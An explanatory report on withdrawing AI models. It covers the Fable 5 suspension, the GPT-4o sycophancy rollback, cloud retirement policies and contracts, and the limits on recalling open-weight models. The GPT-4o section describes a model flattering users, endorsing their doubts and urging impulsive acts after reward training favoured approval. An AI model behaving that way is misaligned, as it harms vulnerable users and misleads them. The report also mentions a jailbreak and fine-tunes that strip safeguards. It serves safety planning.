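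Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. It had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to everyone, and knowing who the users are can substitute for some safeguards. The timing still depended on the government's approval, and in a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

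Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) notes that Fable 5 returned without any US-only restriction. Anthropic had resolved the dispute by changing the model's safeguards, and it did not announce a way to check users' nationality. Unless it has built one since, another order with the same wording would probably cut off all users again.

The public could use Fable 5 for three days, then lost access for more than 18, and the product that returned was slightly different. Some users complained that the model had got worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. The coding complaint fits the new classifier's extra false alarms. The biology complaint is weaker evidence of a change, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests since launch. Still, a business that had tested Fable 5 in June had reason to test it again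 in July.

Subscribers also got less access to Fable 5 when it returned. Anthropic let them spend up to half their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, later extended to 12 July, after which they would have to pay for it separately. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the company then included the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July, at half the weekly allowance, but cut that allowance by a third the same day, which left about 33% of the previous total for Fable 5. Subscribers on cheaper plans got a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage, so these limits seem to reflect a shortage of computing power and not a safety decision. A developer that restores a popular model has to find machines for it again, and after 18 days some of the original ones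 may be in use for other work.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI dealt with a faulty model without interrupting its service. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem for people who were mentally unwell or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The problem was unrelated to thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

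OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version. On Tuesday 29 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

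OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the problem, less than a day to decide on a rollback and about a day to carry it out, so some users had the faulty version for roughly five days. OpenAI spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable, whereas Anthropic cut off Willison's access to Fable 5 within five hours of receiving its order. But OpenAI's users had a working model throughout. Rollback is a good remedy when an update causes the fault and the previous version was sound. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5 to return to, and Opus 4.8 was a weaker model.

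The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals (measures of how good an answer is), and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Other changes, including better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user, may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

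OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results but did not measure flattery. Its safety tests looked mostly for harm that malicious users might cause, and here the users had done nothing wrong. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group, compared their reactions with those of other users, and found that the group liked it. This trial was badly suited to finding the flattery because it measured approval, and giving approval too much weight seems to have caused the problem.

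A few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is subjective. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes were not detailed enough.

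Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) recounts that users spotted the flattery quickly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, so many people could notice and complain. A dangerous capability is much harder to find this way, because most users never ask a model to help with a weapon, and anyone who gets that help has good reason to keep quiet. A developer would therefore probably take longer than three days to notice that a model had crossed a threshold.

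### What has to be ready beforehand

Both companies could act within hours or days because they had some of the machinery in place already. A developer that wants to be able to switch a model off safely needs at least the following:

- A way to end access to each model separately on every route, including the routes that cloud partners control. On 12 June AWS revoked access because Anthropic asked it to.
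- A saved earlier version, or a fallback model with enough spare computing power, which the developer has tested for the same danger.
- Error messages that name a replacement, and notices for customers that staff can publish at once.
- A list of essential users whose identity the developer has already checked.
- Conditions for restoring the model, such as which tests it must pass and who must approve them. In June, Anthropic and the government had to work these out while customers waited.

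The State of AI advises customers to test their fallback before they need it, to have a second supplier for any work that must continue during an outage, and to consider models they can run on their own machines, which no developer can switch off.

A developer can rehearse much of the shutdown before an emergency, for example by refusing a small share of requests for the model and checking that the fallback handles them. This annoys a few customers, but it may be better than discovering during a real shutdown that the fallback cannot take the load.

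Preparation also affects the decision to act, because it lowers the price of a false alarm. Suppose that withdrawing a model while staff investigate would cost C, and that leaving it available would cause harm H if the danger turned out to be real. If p is the probability that it is real, withdrawal is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose a model might cause $1 billion of harm, and the interruption from withdrawing it would cost $100 million. The company should withdraw the model if it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. If a well-tested fallback reduces the cost of the interruption to $20 million, the threshold falls to 2%, so a prepared company can act earlier, on much weaker evidence. This calculation ignores the fact that the company pays for the interruption while other people suffer most of the harm. A company that counted only its own losses would wait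 much longer.

### Withdrawals on a developer's own initiative

No developer is publicly known to have voluntarily withdrawn a model because it crossed a dangerous-capability threshold after release. OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o, but no such threshold was involved. In the Fable 5 case, a government gave the order because it suspected a hole in the model's safeguards. Anthropic had known before launch that the model was strong in cybersecurity.

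Developers have voluntarily held back or restricted models before or at release, but none of the steps described here withdrew a model from customers who already had it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned debut, and it limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers from the start. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this proactive rather than a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

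The gap has several possible explanations. Companies may catch most dangerous models before release, or usually be able to fix them with a patch. They may also fail to notice when a released model crosses a threshold, or notice and keep selling it. A withdrawal could have happened without outsiders recognising it, since a company can retire a model early and give a commercial reason. The public record does not show which explanation matters most.

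The closest thing to a test came just before the June order. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for pulling a model from "hundreds of millions of people". If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, refusing was reasonable, and the case is weak evidence of what it would do if the danger were real. But Anthropic was judging the seriousness of a fault in its own newest product three days after launch, when admitting the fault would have been most expensive.

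## Cloud partners, enterprise contracts and retirement notices

Many businesses rent AI models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, along with storage and computing, and never deal with the developer. The cloud company may run the model on servers that the developer does not control, so the developer may need the cloud company to carry out a withdrawal. Both companies have also told customers how long the model will be available.

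### Who can switch the model off

AWS sells Claude models in two ways. The first is Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers, where AWS runs the servers that answer requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the second way, in which the customer pays through an AWS account but Anthropic runs the service. Google Cloud also offers two versions of Claude, one run by Google and one by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, among the platforms Anthropic operates.

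Whoever runs the servers can reject requests for a model. Anthropic can therefore end access by itself on its own API, on Foundry and on the versions it manages at AWS and Google. On Bedrock it has to ask AWS, as it did in June when it suspended Fable 5. AWS's machines must load a copy of the weights to answer requests, but whether AWS's staff could read or copy the weights depends on the security arrangements between the two companies.

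The operator also sees what customers do with the model. On Bedrock, AWS processes customers' data without sharing it with Anthropic, and sets the usage limits. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and sets the limits. Businesses often choose Bedrock to keep their data with AWS, but this makes misuse harder for Anthropic to find. Anthropic could not search Bedrock conversations as it searched those of its contractors, so it would depend largely on AWS to notice a problem there.

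Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to document how models that needed ASL-3 safeguards would meet the deployment standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That requirement was about preventing misuse, and it did not commit any partner to switching a model off within a certain time.

### Copies in customers' own and classified systems

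Some customers want to run the model in their own data centre or, as classified systems normally require, on a network with no internet connection. The developer then can't block access by rejecting requests on its own servers. It can stop sending updates and tell the customer to stop using the model, but the customer's staff have to shut it down. A technical lock, such as a licence that the software must renew every month, would give the developer back some control. A military customer has good reason to refuse such a lock, because the model might stop working in the middle of an operation.

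How far a supplier may limit a government's use of its model was already contested in 2026. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the company's models could be used and deployed. A developer that takes its safety framework seriously wants to be able to withdraw a model from every customer, while a government wants assurance that no supplier can take away a tool it relies on. A contract could partly satisfy both by requiring the customer's own operators to restrict the model when the developer reports a specified kind of danger, with an exception for operations under way, though the developer would have to trust the customer to comply.

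The published rules for government clouds cover routine retirement, for which Microsoft gives Azure Government customers at least 60 days' notice. According to Microsoft, government clouds typically carry only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Outside that overlap, a government customer that suddenly lost its model might have no earlier version to return to in the same cloud.

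### How much notice suppliers promise

Suppliers retire old models mostly to free computing capacity for new ones. Business customers plan around the promises in suppliers' retirement policies, so these policies matter for safety withdrawals too. The table gives each company's policy for models past the preview (trial) stage unless otherwise noted. The Microsoft and Google policies are from May 2026 and the others from that autumn. AWS has two policies for Bedrock, *Model lifecycle* for models launched on or after 7 September 2026 and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* for earlier ones.

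| Supplier | Minimum availability | Notice before retirement | Exception for safety, security or legal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None stated | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | "Unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline" |
| Anthropic | An earliest retirement date for each model, usually a year after release | 60 days | None in the policy |
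| Amazon Bedrock, older models | 12 months | 6 months | None in the policy |
| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | An earliest date on the model's card, where one applies | 6 months for most, 45 days for some | None of its own; OpenAI's exception applies to GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months; 12 for some developers' models | 60 days; 30 for previews | "Emergency retirement with shortened notice" |
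| Google Cloud | None stated | None stated; Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | None in the policy |

The two written exceptions are broad. Microsoft's applies when a model has "compliance or security issues", and OpenAI's covers "safety or compliance concerns". Neither company defines these terms, says who decides, or sets a minimum notice for an emergency. In August, OpenAI promised in *Deprecations* to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November.

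The Fable 5 case suggests that a supplier can act quickly even where its policy has no exception. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it suspended Fable 5 within hours. The promise covers retirement, not suspension, and Anthropic still lists Fable 5 as retiring no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after its release. The two look similar to customers, since requests to a retired Claude model return a 404 error, the same code that Willison's program received on 12 June.

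Ordinary retirements can also fall short of the stated notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January 2027, giving them half the notice its policy promises for generally available models. OpenAI listed no safety reason in its announcement. AWS promises that older Bedrock models will spend at least six months in "Legacy" status before they are retired, yet in October it gave several early Claude models that status in some regions between 31 and 43 days before their end date. Providers sometimes postpone a retirement instead, as Google Cloud did in September when it moved the date for one Gemini image model from October 2026 to March 2027. Microsoft does not grant extensions.

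The Microsoft entry in the table has an exception for models from other developers. Microsoft warns that the developer may retire such a model on an accelerated schedule, and that the model's own retirement date then overrides the general policy.

### The same model on different timetables

Each operator sets its own retirement dates, so a model withdrawn from one platform may still be available on another. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock customers can use it until 8 April 2027. Claude 3 Sonnet left Anthropic's API in July 2025, and AWS kept it in its Canadian region for another 16 months, until 27 November 2026. A cloud partner can also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to leave Foundry on 14 October 2026, which it says is three months before OpenAI's own date. Fine-tuned versions can stay on Foundry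 for another year.

Even a single company can publish inconsistent information about shutdown dates. A customer with a fine-tuned model reported in a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that one Google page gave no shutdown date and another gave 20 October 2026.

These differences help customers during a commercial retirement by giving them somewhere to go while they prepare, but in a safety withdrawal someone must remember to switch off every version. That includes versions available under private arrangements, because OpenAI and AWS both allow some customers to negotiate continued access after the official end date. O'Brien and colleagues advise keeping a record of every access route and every holder of the weights, which is harder to do for older models. A developer that has retired a model from its own servers may have stopped testing it while a partner still sells it.

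AWS has dealt with the problem for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On Bedrock, the model follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, and has no separate minimum date. If OpenAI retired it early for safety reasons, AWS would have no conflicting promise to keep. This seems a sensible default for any model powerful enough to come under a safety framework.

### Contract terms that help or hinder

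A retirement policy describes the normal end of a model. In an emergency, much depends on the contract.

#### Suspension rights

A suspension clause lets the supplier stop all or part of the service without ending the contract. The clause is most useful to a safety team if it covers dangers in the model itself. If it covers only customer misconduct, the supplier has no clear right to suspend customers who have done nothing wrong.

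Suppliers also need a way to act against one user without suspending a whole account. A company that resells a model may have thousands of users behind one account, and if one of them tries to build malware, the cloud company may have to act against the whole account. Google introduced a partial solution in November, described in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Resellers can attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person and is less likely to penalise the whole project. This depends on resellers sending accurate identifiers, but it addresses a problem O'Brien and colleagues identified in 2023, that developers can't see who uses their customers' products.

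#### Service-level promises

In business contracts, providers often promise that a service will be available for a stated share of the time and offer customers credits if it is not. A 99.9% promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, which would put its availability over 30 days below 40%.

Such a withdrawal may not break the promise if the contract measures the service as a whole, because Anthropic's other models kept working in June. If the contract measures each model separately, the supplier owes credits to everyone who used the withdrawn one. McCann writes that Asian and European businesses were locked out for the whole period "with no recourse".

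#### Remedies

Credits are usually a share of the fee and do not cover the customer's losses. If a company spends $50,000 a month on a model and its contract caps credits at 30%, it would get at most $15,000 back, even if the product it built on the model earned $1 million a month.

Generous remedies are fairer to customers but make a supplier slower to act on weak evidence. In the earlier example of a model that might cause $1 billion of harm, withdrawal was worthwhile if the danger was more than 10% likely to be real. If contracts added $50 million in compensation to the $100 million cost of the interruption, the threshold would rise to 15%.

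Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering. That would protect a developer in Anthropic's position in June, but not one that withdrew a model on its own judgement, unless the suspension clause covered safety. A developer protected only against government orders has a financial reason to wait for one, which is the wrong incentive because the developer will usually know about the danger first. An explicit right to suspend a model for safety reasons without compensating customers, but with a duty to publish the reasons afterwards, would remove that incentive.

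#### Pinned versions

Customers can pin a version by having their software request one exact release, such as the GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025, so that the model's behaviour won't change without warning. They can instead use an alias, a general name that the supplier points to the newest version. Google's aliases switch to a new stable version automatically.

Pinning a model version makes software more predictable but sudden withdrawal more disruptive. A supplier can redirect an alias to a safer version in one step, and customers' products keep working. Requests for a pinned version fail once it is withdrawn, unless the supplier overrides the customer's choice of version.

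Microsoft lets most customers choose in advance how a deployment handles version changes. It can move when a new default version appears, move only when the old one expires, or never move, in which case it stops working at retirement. The second option seems best for most businesses because it keeps the version fixed until it expires, then switches to a replacement. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved these customers to GPT-5.1, including in eight regions where it had not previously sold GPT-5.1 in that form. Microsoft did this on a published schedule, but a supplier that can move customers this way could presumably also do so in an emergency.

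Customers who pay for reserved capacity to get more reliable service have less protection when a model is retired, because Microsoft does not upgrade them automatically. They have to request the move themselves. Microsoft can then shift their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes without interruption, provided it has capacity for the new model.

Pinning also does not guarantee consistent results. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed, but a customer's results depend on the classifiers around the model as well. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July but blocked more coding requests than before.

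### Do the terms follow the advice?

O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers use contracts and set expectations with customers to make restrictions and withdrawals "allowable actions." They also recommended defining fallback options for customers before an interruption.

The published terms partly establish a supplier's right to withdraw a model early, but they do much less to set customers' expectations. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model early, and the GPT-6.1 Sol arrangement extends OpenAI's right to a partner's platform. OpenAI's policy describes a normal retirement in detail but has only half a sentence on an abnormal one. None of the policies in the table describe the smaller steps that a developer would probably try first, such as a lower usage limit, a stricter classifier or an allowlist of essential users. Google Cloud does sell its Gemini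 4 models under special contract terms tied to abuse monitoring, so suppliers can write separate terms for their strongest models.

Fallbacks for ordinary retirements are better developed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually recommend a replacement when they retire a model, and Microsoft moves many customers to one. The replacement is normally newer. After a safety withdrawal, the replacement may well be older and weaker, as when Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5, and businesses have had little encouragement to test their products on older models.

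Agreeing such terms in advance is worthwhile but does not make them easy to use. A large customer can negotiate the safety clause away or insist on 30 days' notice, and a supplier competing for the contract may accept. To bind anyone, the clause probably has to be the same in every contract, which would be easier if the largest suppliers adopted it together.

### Notice when there is no emergency

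OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, suggests how much notice a supplier considers reasonable when nothing dangerous is happening. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date, which was 76 days away. Anthropic happened to give all users of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet models the same length of notice in 2025.

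The six months' notice in OpenAI's retirement policy did not apply because Cursor was the only customer losing access to its models. Cursor had to move its products and users off those models, and OpenAI evidently thought about eleven weeks was enough for that. In June, Anthropic's customers had far less time, and Willison lost access 69 minutes after the public notice. A contract written for a 76-day wind-down would do little to help a customer who loses access in about an hour.

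### Users who did not want to move

Business customers mostly object to retirement because it creates work, but some people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT objected because they were attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. That November, OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice that it would remove the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its API.

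VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a "passionate user movement" to keep the model. It also reports that a critic, Terre, saw the campaign as evidence against the model. He argued that OpenAI's training had made GPT-4o prone to flattering people, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions, and that people resisted its retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them.

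The protests are good evidence that some people depended on the model, though not of how many. They are weaker evidence that the dependence was harmful, since people also campaign to keep discontinued products they like. But flattery was also the fault that led OpenAI to roll back its April 2025 update, and a fault that users enjoy is unusually hard to remove. Most of those affected will experience the withdrawal itself as the harm. Businesses can feel something similar on a smaller scale. Anthropic's list of the costs of retirement includes users having to leave a model they value and researchers losing access to models in the middle of a study.

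Public anger of this kind probably would not stop a company from withdrawing a model that could help make a weapon. It might delay a withdrawal when the evidence is uncertain and the model endangers a minority of users, because the objections come immediately and the people harmed may not complain.

### One business with a pinned model

*Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a post on the technical blog Barking Iguana, describes a fictional company with three features that all call the same specific version of a model. One sorts customers' messages, one drafts replies, and one turns free-text emails into database records. A programmer put the version's name in a settings file 18 months ago, and nobody has changed it since because it works.

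Suppose this company is an insurer that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API. The table compares what it would have to do if it had a year's notice and if it had none. A year is generous, but some providers give that much or more. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API in August 2026, and Microsoft sets most models' retirement dates at launch, 18 months ahead.

| Task | With a year's notice | With no notice |
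|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the model | Staff export Anthropic's usage record, which lists each model by customer key | Staff find the uses as they fail, including jobs that run once a month |
| Fix the request settings | A programmer updates and tests them | The first attempts to call the new model may fail too |
| Retest the answers | Staff run several hundred old emails through the candidates and compare the results with records they have checked | The old instructions go to the new model unchanged |
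| Retest speed and volume | The company tests the new model at full load | It competes for capacity with everyone else who moved that day |
| Check contracts and data rules | Lawyers review any new supplier first | The company uses a supplier it has already approved, or stops |
| Switch over | Both models run side by side for a few weeks | The switch happens in one step, with customers watching |

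Many programmers set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that the same message is always sorted the same way. Claude models since version 4.7 reject unusual temperatures, including zero, with an error. This affects Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5. If the insurer's software sets the temperature to zero, changing the model's name in the settings file will replace one error with another until someone finds the cause.

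Retesting matters most for the feature that writes records, because nobody reads its output before it goes into the database. If the insurer receives 5,000 emails a day, and the error rate rises from 2% with the old model to 5% with an untested replacement, the insurer gets 250 wrong records a day instead of 100. Over an 18-day suspension, that adds 2,700 errors to customers' files, which will take the insurer months to find. A fallback prepared in advance with an error rate of 2.5% would add 450. Having staff enter the records by hand at two minutes each would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time people, so the insurer will probably accept the errors.

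The other two features can fail with less disruption. If the sorting stops, messages go into one queue and customers wait longer. If the drafting stops, staff can write their own replies. Because they already read the drafts, they would notice if a new model's were worse.

Google publishes a long and a short procedure for moving to a new model. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on its developer forum, recommends evaluating the new model, testing it under load, and adjusting instructions or fine-tuning until it matches the old one. For customers whose model is no longer available, Google Cloud recommends switching the software to the suggested upgrade, testing the critical features and deploying. An insurer that received no notice would be following this shorter procedure.

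Like The State of AI, the law firm Steptoe advises against letting anything critical depend on a single model. McCann quotes Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, who wants businesses to plan for a second model in the contract. A second model costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because the insurer has to maintain two sets of instructions and repeat its tests whenever either model changes. The insurer also has to keep using the fallback, because Bedrock customers may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days of inactivity. Sending the fallback 1% of daily traffic would prevent this and let the insurer monitor its quality.

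Fine-tuning makes it harder to switch models. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base model, and its self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. A company that loses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 14 January will have to rely on better instructions or train a replacement elsewhere.

Sometimes customers can replace a model only because they had notice. The maker of a family wellness app explained in another post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, that its data had to be processed in Canada. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Flash would move to extended access in October 2026, and the recommended replacements seemed to run only in global, American and European locations. On 9 November Google Cloud began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash with processing in Canada. If Google had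 withdrawn the old model without warning in the summer, the app's maker would have had to break its own rule or switch the feature off.

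## Recalling models whose weights have been published

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can shut down only the copies it runs itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

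### Why copies survive

A downloaded model can run on a computer that never goes online, and the developer usually has no list of the people who have a copy.

Copies also build up quickly. Three million downloads a month is about 4,000 an hour, so a developer that withdrew such a model after six hours would be doing so after about 25,000 downloads. Some of those would be repeats by the same software, but one person with a copy is enough to put the model back online. If only 500 people had a copy, and each had a one in 100 chance of uploading it again, the chance that none of them would is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

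People change published weights as well as copy them. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but a website searching for exact copies will not find it. Such searches compare hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes its hash.

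Other users fine-tune the model and publish the result under a new name. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish a version that anyone can download. They add that the largest models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, which for now limits the most serious misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Compression and cheaper hardware will probably weaken that limit over time.

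### Four attempts to take a model back

Meta released its LLaMA language model in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and people could soon get the model through several torrents, according to CyberScoop. Someone also filed a request to add a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. A torrent passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

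Meta appears to have responded with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one that described a user's copy as an "unauthorized distribution" and a copyright infringement. That copy went offline, and the chief executive of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. The requests could get a copy removed from a cooperative website, but they did not stop the torrents. Meta had a stronger legal claim than most developers of open models would, because it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA.

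In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers apologised and promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

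OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, kept selling access to WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company had put the model on its servers almost as soon as it came out, left it there under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and had a partner test it on 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, while the Mistral model that Microsoft had built it from scored 89.46. These totals are a rough guide at best, since OctoAI wanted to sell the model, and its total for a third model is lower than that model's score in any single category. WizardLM-2 was probably not especially toxic, but OctoAI decided this itself without waiting for Microsoft. The withdrawal also made the model more popular, because Reddit users wanted to try something they assumed was toxic.

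There were two attempts to recall Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Stability AI, which had provided the computing power to train the model, made the first. When Runway, another company involved in the model's development, published it on Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. According to julien-c in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion opened by one of the site's staff, Hugging Face flagged the page while it waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and that the model had an open licence. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

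Runway itself took down its Stable Diffusion v1.5 page in August 2024, according to the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. The model remained easy to get. Comfy-Org's archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has a file whose hash matches Runway's original and a second file converted to lower precision. A community page on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads of another copy, last updated in September 2024. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past month, so this suggests heavy continuing use, although the number of people is certainly smaller than the number of downloads.

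The removal mainly inconvenienced people whose software fetched the model from Runway's page. A developer posting as dn6 explained that a common way of loading the model should still work for anyone with a saved copy, but would fail for everyone else until they pointed their software at another copy.

In the most recent of the four cases, Civitai, a website that hosts image generators, announced in May 2025 that it would remove models made to depict real people. It was under pressure from payment companies, and it gave the people who had uploaded the models a short time before removal. Users had already begun archiving models that month, and hundreds of them joined a Discord channel to find removed ones and move them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that did this in batches. 404 Media reported on the scale in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance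 notice helps customers of a hosted model move to a replacement, but here it gave people time to make copies.

None of the four models was known to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Respectable websites and companies would probably cooperate more quickly in removing a model known to do so, but criminals would also have more reason to keep it.

### What a developer can still do

A developer that finds a published model dangerous has several options, but they mostly affect people who want to cooperate or who depend on someone else's computers.

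| Step | What it can achieve | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official page | Stops downloads from that page and breaks software that relies on it | Saved copies, mirrors and modified versions |
| Send takedown notices | Removes particular copies from cooperative websites | Torrents, private copies and copying that the licence allows |
| Change the licence | Sets terms for future versions | Versions already released under an irrevocable licence |
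| Ask hosting companies to stop | Cuts off customers who cannot run the model themselves | Hosts that refuse, and people with their own hardware |
| Stop updates, or publish a safer version | Encourages careful users to move on | Anyone who prefers the dangerous version |
| Warn defenders | Gives them time to prepare | The model itself |

A takedown notice needs a legal basis. One commenter on the Stable Diffusion dispute quoted the model's licence, which gave every user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model and anything derived from it. If that reading is right, neither company could have used copyright to recall the model from people who followed the licence. A developer could choose a revocable licence, but that would make the model less useful to honest businesses and would not stop criminals. Licences that forbid harmful uses are also hard to enforce.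 Tse and colleagues cite research which found that people often drop these restrictions when they upload modified versions.

Asking hosting companies to stop offering the model is probably the most useful step for very large models, since few people can run them at home. The developer would first need to find the companies, and OctoAI's listing used a different name, so a search for "WizardLM" could have missed it. Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's origin, either by comparing its weights with those of known models or by hiding a watermark in the weights before release. Tse and colleagues accept that someone can defeat both with some effort. The number of models also makes enforcement difficult, and Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

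Stopping updates does the least, and it may leave honest users worse off because their copies keep any faults that a later version would have repaired. Publishing a repaired version is better, but it helps only those who install it, whereas a company that fixes a hosted model changes it for everyone at once.

A developer can warn defenders even if it cannot find the copies of its model. If the model turned out to be good at finding flaws in a particular kind of software, the developer could tell that software's maintainers so they could fix it. If the model posed a biological danger, the developer could alert companies that make DNA to order and ask them to screen orders more carefully. Publicity made WizardLM-2 more popular, so a developer would probably do better to contact hosting companies and defenders privately before deleting the model's page and publicly explaining why.

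### What developers of open models say they would do

Few developers of open models have published plans for recalling them. The most relevant document is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the research organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, was one of the companies that had promised a safety framework but not published one by 2025.

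The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model and should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone one. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model, which has crossed a line such as providing serious help with a biological attack. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses" because nobody can reverse the release.

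This is candid, but it is not much of a plan. Tse and colleagues describe tools such as watermarks, shared early warnings, and identity checks and usage monitoring by hosting platforms. They don't say who would contact the platforms, how quickly, or what the platforms should then do. Their document is general guidance for developers and does not commit Z.AI to any of these steps.

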